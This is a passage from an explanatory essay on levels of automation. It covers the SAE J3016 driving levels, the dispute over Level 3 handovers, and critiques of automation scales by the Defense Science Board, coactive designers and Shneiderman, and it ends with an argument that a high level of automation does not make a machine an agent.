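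The disagreement continued in print in 2024 without a new experiment to settle it. Driving studies have since added much more data, but their findings conflict too. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated driving found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. For now, the degree of automation is a reasonable guide to the direction of effects in simple laboratory tasks, but an uncertain guide for trained crews in complex plants.

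Both sides in this dispute measured people, or people and machines working together, by recording response times, errors, effort and what operators knew about the situation. Nobody tested whether the machine had goals or represented the world, which would have been irrelevant to a model built to predict human performance. The procedure system in the nuclear study worked through steps that people had written in advance. If engineers replaced it with a program that devised its own steps towards a goal, but left the crew the same work, the degree of automation would stay the same.

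## How does SAE J3016 assign a driving level?

J3016 covers only driving a vehicle in traffic on public roads, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's levels can grade almost any decision and the four stages can describe almost any work that uses information. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued J3016 in January 2014. It took most of the levels from a scheme by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth for full automation. The April 2021 edition is still current. SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publish a technically equivalent text, which ISO has marked for revision.

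### What counts as driving

SAE International distinguishes three kinds of effort in driving. Strategic effort is trip planning, such as deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is the split-second work of staying in lane or avoiding a sudden obstacle. The dynamic driving task covers tactical and operational effort but not strategic effort.

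This task includes steering, controlling the speed, planning manoeuvres and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It also includes watching the road and responding to what happens there, which SAE calls object and event detection and response. For example, a driver does this by noticing a ball rolling into the street, realising that a child may follow, and braking.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. A feature might, for example, work only on motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with clear lane markings. These conditions must all hold at once, although the feature may cope with a brief lapse. If the lane markings fade for a short stretch, it may steer by a digital map or follow the car ahead. If they stay faded, it has to stop driving or get help.

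Fallback is what happens when the system leaves its domain or a fault prevents it from driving reliably. A person who performs the fallback may keep driving, for instance by steering around a crash that the system could not handle. A system that performs the fallback has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It might pull onto the hard shoulder, turn on the hazard lights and call for assistance.

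### Five questions

In slides for designers, SAE International sets out the grading procedure as a chain of yes-or-no questions. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Does the feature continuously control steering or speed in response to objects and events? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it control both steering and speed? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does the driver have to supervise it in normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
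4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only in limited conditions? If so, it is Level 4, and otherwise it is Level 5.

The table shows the resulting division of work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
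| 1, driver assistance | One each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The first question excludes some devices that seem automatic. Emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it leaves the driver's role unchanged. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed for hours but doesn't respond to the car in front. Both are Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is Level 1.

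At Level 2, the system detects some objects and events but misses others, so the driver has to keep watching. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but has to remain receptive to a request to take over. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm, which people can hear and respond to without monitoring it. The person at Level 3 should also react to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre, even without a request, but doesn't have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror.

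At Level 4, anyone in the car is a passenger and can sleep. Level 5 adds the ability to drive anywhere a typically skilled person reasonably could. A Level 5 car may still pull over and wait during a blizzard or a flood, because a person would have to do the same. It would also still be Level 5 if its maker limited it to one country for legal or commercial reasons.

SAE International acknowledges that it combined two separate things, the person's role and the operational design domain, into one list for simplicity. As a result, "Level 4" could describe a feature that parks a car or one that drives it across a city. A manufacturer has to state a feature's domain as well as its level to describe it properly.

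### Features and design intent

SAE J3016 assigns a level to each driving automation feature, so one car can have features at several levels. A car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 assistance on motorways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. A driver could use all four on one journey, and the driving would be at Level 0 whenever they were all off. The features may share cameras, computers and software, so nearly the same machine can operate at different levels.

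The manufacturer decides what a feature should do and assigns its level. SAE International says that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level for certain, so levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A level describes how the manufacturer intends the system and the person to divide the work. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that a developer who states a level and a domain is making a promise to the public about what the feature can do.

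A feature's level depends on what it is designed to do, so the level doesn't change when the feature or its user falls short. A Level 5 feature doesn't automatically become Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature has failed in their role, but the role and the level stay the same. A prototype meant to eventually drive alone is Level 4 even while a test driver behind the wheel watches the road and intervenes.

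An observer on the pavement could see two cars make the same turn, each with a watchful person in the driver's seat, and be unable to tell that one was using a Level 2 feature and the other a Level 4 prototype. The levels differ because the designers expect different things from the person in each car. Inspecting the software might reveal more, but SAE J3016 assigns the level based only on which parts of the driving the system performs, not how it performs them.

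The level also does not measure how well a car drives. A clumsy feature and a superb one have the same level if their designers gave them the same role. The standard classifies features but sets no requirements for them, and SAE International warns against calling a feature unsafe because it does not meet the definition of a particular level.

### Whether the levels are ordered

SAE International calls its levels nominal, but it also writes of "higher levels of driving automation" and says its scheme provides a step-wise progression. It specifically denies that a higher number means a feature is better, is more sophisticated or will reach the market later.

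A higher level doesn't necessarily require more sophisticated technology. Level 4 airport shuttles have run for decades on enclosed tracks, where barriers keep everything else out of the way. A Level 3 feature that drives among other traffic in bad weather needs much more capable technology.

From Level 0 to Level 4, the levels are ordered by human involvement, with each step giving the system another part of the driving. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 leaves the person's role unchanged and expands the conditions in which the system can drive. Inagaki suggests that "modes" might have been a better word than "levels", since a higher number does not mean a better car.

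SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. A Level 3 feature might stop safely by itself in most situations, but the person still has to be ready to take over in the rest, so calling it "nearly Level 4" could mislead someone into thinking it is safe to sleep.

### A motorway assistant and a driverless taxi

Motorway assistants on the roads in 2026 illustrate the procedure. This kind of feature keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. It controls both steering and speed, so it is above Level 1, and it needs supervision, so it is Level 2. Some cars brake to a halt if the driver shows no sign of supervising, but the feature is still Level 2 because the driver's job is still to watch the road.

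A driverless taxi that serves part of a city steers, controls its speed and monitors the road without supervision. If a fault develops, it pulls over and parks by itself. It is Level 4 rather than Level 5 because it can't operate outside its area.

Such a taxi may still get help from people in an office. In one example from SAE International, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In another, a car can't find a way past unexpected roadworks, so the assistant sends it a new path. The assistant may even give the system revised goals.

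The car remains at Level 4 because the system still does all the driving. It has already stopped safely when the assistant looks at the bag, and it would stay stopped if nobody answered. The passenger would be late, but nobody would have to take over to prevent a crash. If the car relied on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, the feature would be Level 3.

SAE distinguishes this help from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates from elsewhere in real time. Remote driving is not driving automation. If a remote driver takes a broken-down Level 4 delivery van back to its depot, for example, the van's automated system is not driving it. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European list of terms, still uses this definition. For low-speed Level 4 vehicles, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025) uses the broader term "remote support",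 which covers both giving information and temporarily driving, so readers can't tell from the term alone which of these a person does.

The boundary is harder to draw when an assistant supplies a path. Planning manoeuvres is part of the dynamic driving task, so an assistant who plans a way around roadworks seems to be doing some of the driving. A proposal for United Nations rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, has the same difficulty, because it describes people supporting tactical functions while the system still performs the entire driving task.

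The best defence of SAE's position is that the assistant only proposes a path. The system still has to follow it, watch for pedestrians and brake if one steps out. This explains why the assistant is not a driver, but it is a less convincing reason to say that the system did all the planning.

Industry guidance assigns responsibility in the same way. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the vehicle-safety specialist Koopman says that remote assistance has no responsibility for safety-critical functions. Frequent calls for help might make a taxi service expensive, but Koopman doesn't consider them a safety problem in themselves. The danger would be a car that needed help and didn't call for it.

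### The dispute over Level 3

Level 3 allows people to stop watching the road but still relies on them in an emergency. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests help. Inagaki calculates that a car travels 333 metres during a ten-second handover at 120 kilometres an hour, and 167 metres at 60. Someone who hasn't been watching has to understand the situation and take control within that distance.

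Even professionals can fail when they have to take over from automation. Inagaki gives the example of Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected in 2009 after its airspeed readings became inconsistent. The crew then handled the aircraft badly, and it crashed. Inagaki also reports that an international airline pilot who flies 800 to 900 hours a year flies by hand for only about three of those hours. One accident can't show how often drivers would fail, but most drivers have far less training than an airline crew.

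Inagaki and Sheridan compared four ways a car could ask its driver to take over. Three correspond to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and to the later level 6.5. The fourth is a plain request with a deadline, which, as they read J3016, is how Level 3 is supposed to work.

The comparison uses expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here *p* is the probability that the driver takes over, *a* is the benefit if they do, *b* is the benefit if the system makes the car safe by itself, and *c* is the harm if nobody controls the car. Where the driver can refuse, *v* is the probability that they do. An immediate handover leaves less time, so the driver is less likely to respond (*p′*) and may drive less well (*a′*).

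| Request | What happens without a response | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take over; the system stays on until you do (level 5) | The system tries to make the car safe | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* |
| Take over by the deadline, or refuse (level 6) | The system switches off at the deadline; after a refusal, it tries to make the car safe | *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c* |
| Take over by the deadline (plain request) | The system switches off at the deadline | *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* |
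| Take over now (level 6.5) | The system switches off almost at once | *p′a′* − (1 − *p′*)*c* |

The designs appear in order from best to worst. Staying on is better than the plain request by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), because when the driver fails to respond, the system attempts a safe stop instead of leaving the car with nobody in control. If drivers take over nine times in ten, and *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *c* is 50, the plain request is worth 4 and staying on is worth 9.6.

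This ranking assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to both requests, but they might respond less often if they knew that the car would look after itself. With the same values, a plain request that worked 99 per cent of the time would be worth 9.4, and staying on would be worth less than that if the response rate dropped below 85 per cent. The ranking could therefore be reversed, but in this example only if drivers were extremely reliable without a backup and much less reliable with one.

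Inagaki concludes that Level 3 with a plain request for the driver to take over is not a sensible goal for engineers. Inagaki also argues that the 2016 edition of J3016 has no level for the better design. That design isn't Level 3, because the system can perform the fallback, and it isn't Level 4, because the system expects the driver to respond. The 2014 edition classified it as "High Automation", so Inagaki and Sheridan proposed restoring that category between Levels 3 and 4, or widening Level 3 to include the design.

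The calculation is a stronger argument about which features to build than about how to classify them. It gives the system a benefit, *b*, for making the car safe, but many Level 3 features are at Level 3 because they can't always make the car safe. A feature might stop safely when there is a clear hard shoulder but need a person when there isn't. The calculation is a good reason not to sell such a feature, but SAE could agree and still need a category to describe it.

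The claim about a missing level is also weaker now. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), one of the main aims of the 2021 edition was to clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4. One of that edition's Level 4 examples is a motorway feature that alerts the person in the driver's seat shortly before the motorway ends. If the person is asleep, the system stops the car safely. In the 2018 edition, a Level 4 system could issue a "request to intervene", but the 2021 edition reserves that term for Level 3, where safety depends on the response. Inagaki and Sheridan's preferred design would now seem to be Level 4, if the system could always make the car safe.

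According to the 2021 edition, a Level 3 vehicle may have a "failure mitigation strategy" for when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. For example, it might stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE International treats this as a function of the vehicle that begins after the automated driving system has switched off, so it doesn't affect the level. Because the strategy is optional, a car that nobody controls after the deadline could still meet the definition of Level 3.

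A Level 4 system may also reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane. From the car behind, this would look the same as a Level 3 car stopping because its driver didn't respond to a request to take over. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the minimal risk condition ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects which level a car is assigned. If a car always stops in its lane when its driver fails to respond, its level depends on whether the stop counts as the system's fallback or as something the vehicle does afterwards.

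### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

SAE International objects to the word "autonomous" because cars do not govern themselves, and it gives two further, practical reasons for avoiding the word. First, the word can hide a car's dependence on data from other vehicles or a control centre. A system that needs such data is better described as "cooperative", though SAE accepts that a system without this dependence could be autonomous in the roboticists' sense. Second, people use the word inconsistently. Some apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some American state laws apply it roughly from Level 3 upwards.

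The remark about self-governance rests on the claims that automated driving systems run on algorithms and that they obey their users. Obedience has exceptions, since SAE allows a Level 4 system to delay handing over control in a tight bend, or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. But engineers wrote the rule for that delay, so it is poor evidence that the car governs itself. If running on algorithms ruled out self-governance, no computer program could govern itself, whatever it did, and SAE offers no argument for so broad a conclusion. The claim about obedience is more informative because it concerns where the car's purposes come from.

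The levels leave out those purposes because the dynamic driving task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. SAE International regards these as the user's decisions, even when software helps with the route. It acknowledges that a fleet of driverless taxis or delivery vehicles might automate the timing, routes and even choice of destinations, but the software would still serve purposes that the fleet's dispatcher had defined.

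Automating these choices would not change the level. Suppose a dispatcher sends one Level 4 taxi to wait outside a railway station, while another chooses to wait there after predicting where the next passengers will be. The second taxi has made a decision that people usually make, but both are Level 4.

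## Do the numbers form a real scale?

SAE International can defend giving both taxis the same level by pointing out that its levels cover only the driving. People who call one whole machine more automated than another cannot use this defence, because they need a ranking that covers everything the machine does.

On the ordinal scale of mineral hardness, a mineral ranks above those it can scratch. Levels of automation have no such test, so someone has to judge which of two arrangements leaves the person with less to do. That judgement makes sense only if "less to do" is a single quantity and each machine has a single amount of it, and critics of the levels deny both.

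### One machine at several levels

By 2012 the US Department of Defense had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy", its usual name for levels of automation. A task force of independent advisers found these studies of little help to designers and told the department to abandon the levels in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). One reason was that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. An uncrewed aircraft would be at a high level and a low level at the same time if it followed its route by itself while one person aimed the camera and another chose what to look for.

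Defenders of the levels accept this. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treats the level as something designers choose separately for each function. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adds that either the operator or the system can change the level of any function over time.

The defence works, but it means that a machine no longer has a single level. A machine with four functions has four grades, and it clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as high on all four and higher on at least one. If we drew the grades of two machines at random from 1 to 10, the chance that the first machine's grade on any one function is no higher than the second's would be 0.55. The chance that this holds for all four functions would be 0.55⁴, or about 0.09. Either machine could be the lower one, so we could rank only about 18 per cent of pairs. The true share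 is probably higher, because a designer who automates one function heavily may well automate the others too. To rank the remaining pairs, someone would have to decide how many steps of navigation are worth one step of target selection.

### Steps that take away different things

Grading each function separately doesn't help if the steps within a function measure different things, as Johnson and colleagues argue they do. Some of the verbs in Sheridan and Verplank's original table, such as getting options, selecting one and starting the action, describe work on the task, which one party could do alone. Others, such as requesting, approving and telling, describe teamwork, which takes two. Johnson and colleagues ask whether starting an action is worth more than telling someone about it, and answer that it probably depends on the action and the information.

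One can defend the order of the ten levels without deciding how a veto compares with a report, because the operator loses something at each step and gains nothing. In the example of the lost instrument on the seabed, as the levels rise the operator loses first the job of starting the grasp, then the power to prevent it by staying silent, then the veto, and finally the automatic report. An operator who has lost both the veto and the report is left with less than one who has lost only the veto.

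However, the ten rows form an order only because of which arrangements Sheridan and Verplank chose for their table, and the wider range of possible designs has no such order. Johnson and colleagues point out that whoever finds the options can also filter them. Suppose the thin bracket looks like the worst place to grip the instrument but is in fact the only safe one. A level 3 computer leaves it off the list, and the operator chooses freely between the handle and the frame. A level 6 computer that gives more information than the table requires displays all three points, announces that it will take the handle in one minute, and waits for objections. The first operator has more authority over the choice, but the second knows more about the options and may be more likely to prevent a bad grasp. Which of them has the larger part in the decision depends on how much authority and information matter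 in that case.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

The Defense Science Board's report prompted a longer critique a year later, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). The first myth it lists is that autonomy has a single dimension. The paper builds on Johnson and colleagues' distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Everyday language uses both senses. French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*, and an autonomous region is one that outsiders don't govern.

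Bradshaw and colleagues plot a machine's freedom against its competence. A machine that is low on both is a burden to its operators. If it has more freedom than competence, people are trusting it too much, and if it has more competence than freedom, they are relying on it too little. Their example of too little reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. Mistakes would have had serious consequences, so a large team of engineers directed the rovers closely and never made full use of what the rovers could do alone. NASA could have given them more freedom without changing their design, which is good evidence that freedom and competence vary separately.

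How much this matters depends on which dimension the levels grade. From level 5 upwards, Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly concerns what the computer may do without permission, which is a narrow kind of self-directedness within a task someone else has set. A careful user could say that the number grades this and not competence, so a computer that chose the worst grip every time could still be at level 10. SAE International likewise says that a higher level does not mean a better feature.

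Almost any machine is self-sufficient at a small enough task, as SUPERMAN's nut program illustrated, so a machine's place on a scale of self-sufficiency would depend on how the task was defined. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles that the US military research agency DARPA organised. The best entrants drove the course without help, which made them fully autonomous at that task, but they could not have fetched groceries from a shop. Some unsuccessful entrants could follow a road but not deal with traffic. One could call those vehicles semi-autonomous, or redefine the task as following an empty road and call the same vehicles fully autonomous without any further engineering.

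Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which works well by itself in a house but not outdoors in Antarctica. They add that people are no different. A US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends heavily on the rest of the team. They conclude that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every situation. That is a very high standard. An engineer who calls a thermostat autonomous usually means that it is autonomous at controlling the heating, and the word is harmless as long as people understand that it refers only to that task.

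### Work that two parties do together

Bradshaw and colleagues also reject an idea that these objections leave unchallenged, that work comes in separate pieces which a designer can assign to either the person or the machine. They argue that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. For example, someone whose household robot does a chore has to set the goal, watch the robot's progress and step in when it goes wrong, none of which was part of doing the chore by hand.

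*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) applies this argument to driving. SAE's Level 2 leaves the driver "the remainder" of the driving task. Canellas and Haga call this leftover allocation, in which engineers automate whatever they can and assume that a person will manage the rest. At Level 2 the remainder is mostly monitoring, which people do badly over long periods. The driver must also decide when the system cannot handle a situation, although much of what it is doing is hidden. The level does not indicate whether anyone can do all of these remaining tasks together.

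Canellas and Haga go further and describe fatal crashes involving Level 2 cars as symptoms of the levels themselves. This is harder to accept, because manufacturers could have built and sold the same features if SAE had never numbered them, and the standard contains no instruction to build a Level 2 car. Their narrower claim, that a regulator who looks only at "who does what" will miss foreseeable accidents, is much better supported.

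Johnson and colleagues propose an alternative called coactive design, which starts from what the person and the computer need from each other. They add two columns to a row of Sheridan and Verplank's table, one for what the person needs from the computer and one for what the computer needs from the person. To approve an action, the person needs to know the computer's reasons and how confident it is. To select an action, the computer needs information about the person's preferences. Some of these needs are hard constraints, and the work stops if they aren't met. Others are soft, such as a warning or a message that the job is running late. The work could continue without them, but Johnson and colleagues suggest that they separate great teams from good ones.

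In its later form, coactive design has three requirements, which apply to both parties:

- **Observability.** Each can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and what state it is in.
- **Predictability.** Each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability.** Each can influence what the other does next.

Two undersea arms at level 5 could differ on all three. One arm's computer displays the word "handle" and a button marked "approve". The other's shows all three grasp points, a confidence rating for each and the path the arm will take, and it lets the operator drag the hand to the frame instead. Both are at level 5 because they act only with the operator's approval, but the second would be much easier to work with.

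This example shows that a level leaves a lot out, but that isn't a defect in a scale, just as a hardness scale isn't defective because it leaves out a mineral's colour. The argument is more damaging when the work has no separate pieces to grade. Bradshaw and colleagues describe human analysts and software working together on cyber security so closely that neither hands a task to the other. The original level 6 has some of this difficulty too. At that level, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, so the person must be watching while the computer works. But the table lists the functions as a sequence of turns and, as Johnson and colleagues note, has no function for stopping.

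### What the Defense Science Board proposed instead

The Board wanted designers to examine a system from three points of view. The first is the chain of command, since the person flying an aircraft, the leader of a team and the commander of a mission make different decisions and could each use different help. The second is the timeline, since software might plan the route before take-off, check during the flight whether the plan is out of date, and sort the collected data on the way home. The third is a set of five trade-offs that the Board thought designers usually made without noticing.

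| What designers have to balance | Possible benefit | Possible unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| The best performance in expected conditions, and resilience in unexpected ones | More precise results in situations that designers understand | A brittle system |
| Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still makes sense | Better use of computing resources | Persisting with the wrong plan |
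| Central and distributed action | Decisions at the right level of command | High costs of coordination |
| Local and overall views | A good balance between area and detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Short-term and long-term goals | Risks managed according to priorities | A breakdown in cooperation |

This framework can't be used to say which of two aircraft is more autonomous. The Board saw little point in grading a vehicle by itself, because it regarded autonomy as a capability of people and machines together. Yet it also described autonomy as a continuum, running from complete human control to delegation with only high-level supervision. Read literally, the Board objected to separate steps and to one grade per vehicle, but not to the idea that people can delegate more or less.

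The Board based its case that the levels did harm on what its members saw and heard. They watched the armed services, and even groups within a single service, spend time and money on competing definitions. They also found brittle systems that needed extra staff. But the Board blamed some of the same problems on the rush to get uncrewed vehicles into combat, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the levels.

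### Control and automation as two axes

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that a person must lose control as a machine becomes more automated, which most of the other critics don't question. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces the single line with two axes, one for human control and one for automation. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, which people like. Airbags and pacemakers involve high automation and little human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Shneiderman wants most designs for complex and poorly understood tasks to be high on both axes.

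Shneiderman's better example in support of a second axis is a surgical robot that allows more precise incisions in organs that are difficult to reach. The surgeon directs the cut and the machine carries it out more finely than a hand could, so a single function is both highly automated and under close human control. Sheridan and Verplank's scale would place the robot near the bottom because it decides nothing, and the rating would reflect almost none of what it contributes. A modern camera is a weaker example. It is also highly automated and leaves its user in control, but it focuses automatically while the photographer chooses the picture, so a defender of the levels could grade those two functions separately without adding an axis.

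The second axis therefore describes something real, but Shneiderman gives neither axis a unit or a procedure for placing a device on it. "Human control" also covers several things, including skill, the power to override and the satisfaction of doing something oneself. The proposal is more useful as a reminder that designers can aim for both high human control and high automation than as a measurement. Shneiderman also unfairly describes Sheridan and Verplank as having computer autonomy as a central goal. They proposed supervisory control because full autonomy was out of reach.

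Shneiderman disagrees with the coactive designers as well. He thinks computers are not teammates or partners and should support people as tools do. Both sides want the operator to see what the machine is doing and be able to redirect it, so the dispute over the word "teammate" may matter less to a designer than either side suggests.

### The 2018 exchange

In March 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber and replies from other specialists. Kaber had devised the ten arrangements of 1999 with Endsley. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises several complaints that Kaber acknowledged. One was that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, though Kaber still thought the levels were worth repairing.

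*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), a later talk, proposes repairing the levels by adding descriptions of how people are likely to respond to each division of work. A designer could look up a level and find the expected performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Kaber tried this on SAE's scheme and produced a different Level 3, in which the person does more of the navigation and monitoring.

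Jamieson and Skraaning thought this would fail for lack of data. They quoted Price's 1985 warning that methods of function allocation depended on large amounts of data about human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design. Price said that such data did not exist and probably never would. More than thirty years later, Jamieson and Skraaning still saw no sign of them and suspected that the concepts themselves were at fault. They also described questions from their own work on nuclear plants that the levels could not help answer, such as whether operators should deal with many automated devices separately or through one program that coordinates them.

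Kaber had also argued that designers should not give up the levels without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning rightly rejected this, because the lack of a better measure does not make a faulty one sound.

Endsley defended the levels more directly. According to the National Academies, whose committee Endsley chaired, she and Kaber made four points. First, levels give a definite meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous". Second, they let researchers study the effects of automation on people systematically. Third, they can change during operation, so they don't require a fixed division of work. Fourth, they concern decisions that every designer has to make. The second point depends on the disputed experiments about human performance. The fourth is the hardest to rebut, because the designer of an undersea arm must decide whether it may close its hand without the operator's approval, even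 if the designer rejects the numbered scale.

None of the four points shows that the levels measure one quantity. The National Academies in effect concede that the level is only part of the description, because they list it beside other choices, including how detailed a person's instructions to the machine must be. An operator might program every step, pick from a "playbook" of prepared behaviours, or state only a goal. Two machines could act with equal freedom once started but take very different amounts of work to instruct.

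Other researchers took positions between repairing the levels and rejecting them. In Kaber's later summary, Cummings saw no use for the levels beyond classifying systems, while Miller thought they could reveal some causes of human performance but missed details that designers need. Naikar objected that they record who does a job but not who could do it, which matters when people and machines have to cover for one another. Wickens wanted to keep a modified version. Kaber's own response, in the 2019 talk, was to use different methods at different stages of design: the original levels for the first concept, the more detailed ones later, and coactive design for much of the work once there is a prototype to test.

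Sheridan was less ambitious for the levels than Kaber was. Canellas and Haga quote his 2018 reply, in which he wrote that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road safety regulator's use of the SAE levels as an example of levels that did not suit their context. He doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". He had already expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously people took the published list.

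### One function at one time

The Defense Science Board, though hostile to the levels, had a similar idea of what Sheridan meant them to do. It described them as a vocabulary for the state of interaction between person and machine at a given time during a mission. The levels can still be used this way. An engineer who reads "Level 6 for the choice of grip, during this dive" knows that the computer will act unless the operator objects in time. The objections about several functions and changing roles don't apply, because the description covers one function during one period. It also implies nothing about competence, and nobody has to compare it with a level for steering.

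Organisations run into problems when they treat the next level as the next thing to build. The Board found that military roadmaps based on levels led programmers to focus on the machine's functions rather than on the displays and tools that would show operators what it was doing. The services then needed more people to fill the gaps, so a project could reach a higher level and need a larger crew.

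Using the levels to rank whole systems has also caused problems. Jamieson and Skraaning report that a group working on automated oil drilling reviewed the levels over five or six meetings. When its representative asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone found them useful, nobody said yes. One workshop is weak evidence, but several airlines reached the same view after years of practice. Their first policies defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently, and the many possible combinations don't fall into a single order. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation, without assigning it a level.

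## Does a high level of automation make a machine an agent?

Suppose an engineer grades one function of a machine with care and arrives at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Nobody has any say in what the machine does at that step, so it is tempting to conclude that the machine is acting for itself. There is a short argument against this conclusion:

1. A level of automation describes how a machine and a person share a task.
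2. They can start to share it differently while the machine stays the same, and very different machines can share tasks with people in the same way.
3. On most accounts of agency, whether a machine is an agent depends on what the machine itself is like.
4. So a high level of automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency.

A machine's level of automation can change without any change to the machine itself. A purchasing program might send each proposed order to an inbox and place the order only if it is approved. At first, a manager reads the proposals and rejects some of them. Before going on holiday, the manager sets the inbox to approve everything automatically. The program runs the same code as before and cannot detect the change, but its level of automation is now higher because no person has a say in its orders. If that level determined whether the program was an agent, the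 manager would have made it one by changing an inbox setting.

The third step fits both kinds of account described earlier. Davidson's followers look for mental states that cause behaviour, and Russell and Norvig look at how a machine turns what it perceives into actions. Neither approach requires knowing who approved the action.

Without examples, these steps don't quite prove the conclusion. It could still happen that every machine at level 10 is an agent, or that no machine at level 5 is.

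### Examples at both ends of the scale

A garden timer opens a valve at six every morning and closes it ten minutes later. Its owner is away for the month, so nobody approves the watering, can stop it or hears about it afterwards. The timer has no sensors, so it would water the garden even in a thunderstorm, and it fails even Russell and Norvig's broad definition of an agent.

The timer arguably isn't at level 10, because Sheridan and Verplank were grading decisions and it was the owner who decided when to water. This objection doesn't apply to a robot that selects all its movements at random, an example Dung gives in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Dung accepts that such a robot could, strictly speaking, function and affect the world without anyone's help, but denies that it is an agent, because it has no goals. A lottery machine also selects at random. It picks the winning numbers, which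 a person could do by pulling slips from a hat, and the rules forbid anyone to overrule it.

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that you can be responsible for the harm done by a device you chose to use knowing it was dangerous, even if it runs on a randomising algorithm and you can neither predict nor control the harm. He concludes that a machine could threaten human responsibility only if it were an agent in some substantial sense, and that being out of control is not enough.

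A machine at a low level of automation may still be an agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can require a very capable system to consult its user before each action. Such a system might work out why a program keeps crashing, devise a repair, and then ask permission to open every file. Its reasoning could be exactly the same if it didn't have to ask. Anyone who thinks the system becomes an agent only when it can stop asking has to explain what it lacked before besides permission.

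People work under the same restriction. A company's buyer may research suppliers, compare their prices and negotiate a contract, but need a manager's signature on every order. The buyer would be at level 5 if graded like a machine, yet nobody doubts that the buyer is an agent. Needing approval therefore doesn't prevent something from being an agent, which is all the argument requires. The comparison can't show that the program is an agent, because the buyer can also argue with the manager, resign or go home and cook dinner, while the program may do nothing except propose repairs.

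### Agency and autonomy as separate settings

Feng and colleagues observe that earlier writers often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it.

Their example involves two agents. The first can use a calculator but can't browse the web, so it can do very little. But it runs constantly in the background of its user's application and performs many calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The second has many tools but asks its user for feedback to make sure that its next actions are the best ones, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

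The distinction between agency and autonomy is useful in practice because developers can adjust the two separately. A developer worried about an agent's mistakes could take away its web browser, which would lower its agency, or make it ask before every purchase, which would lower its autonomy.

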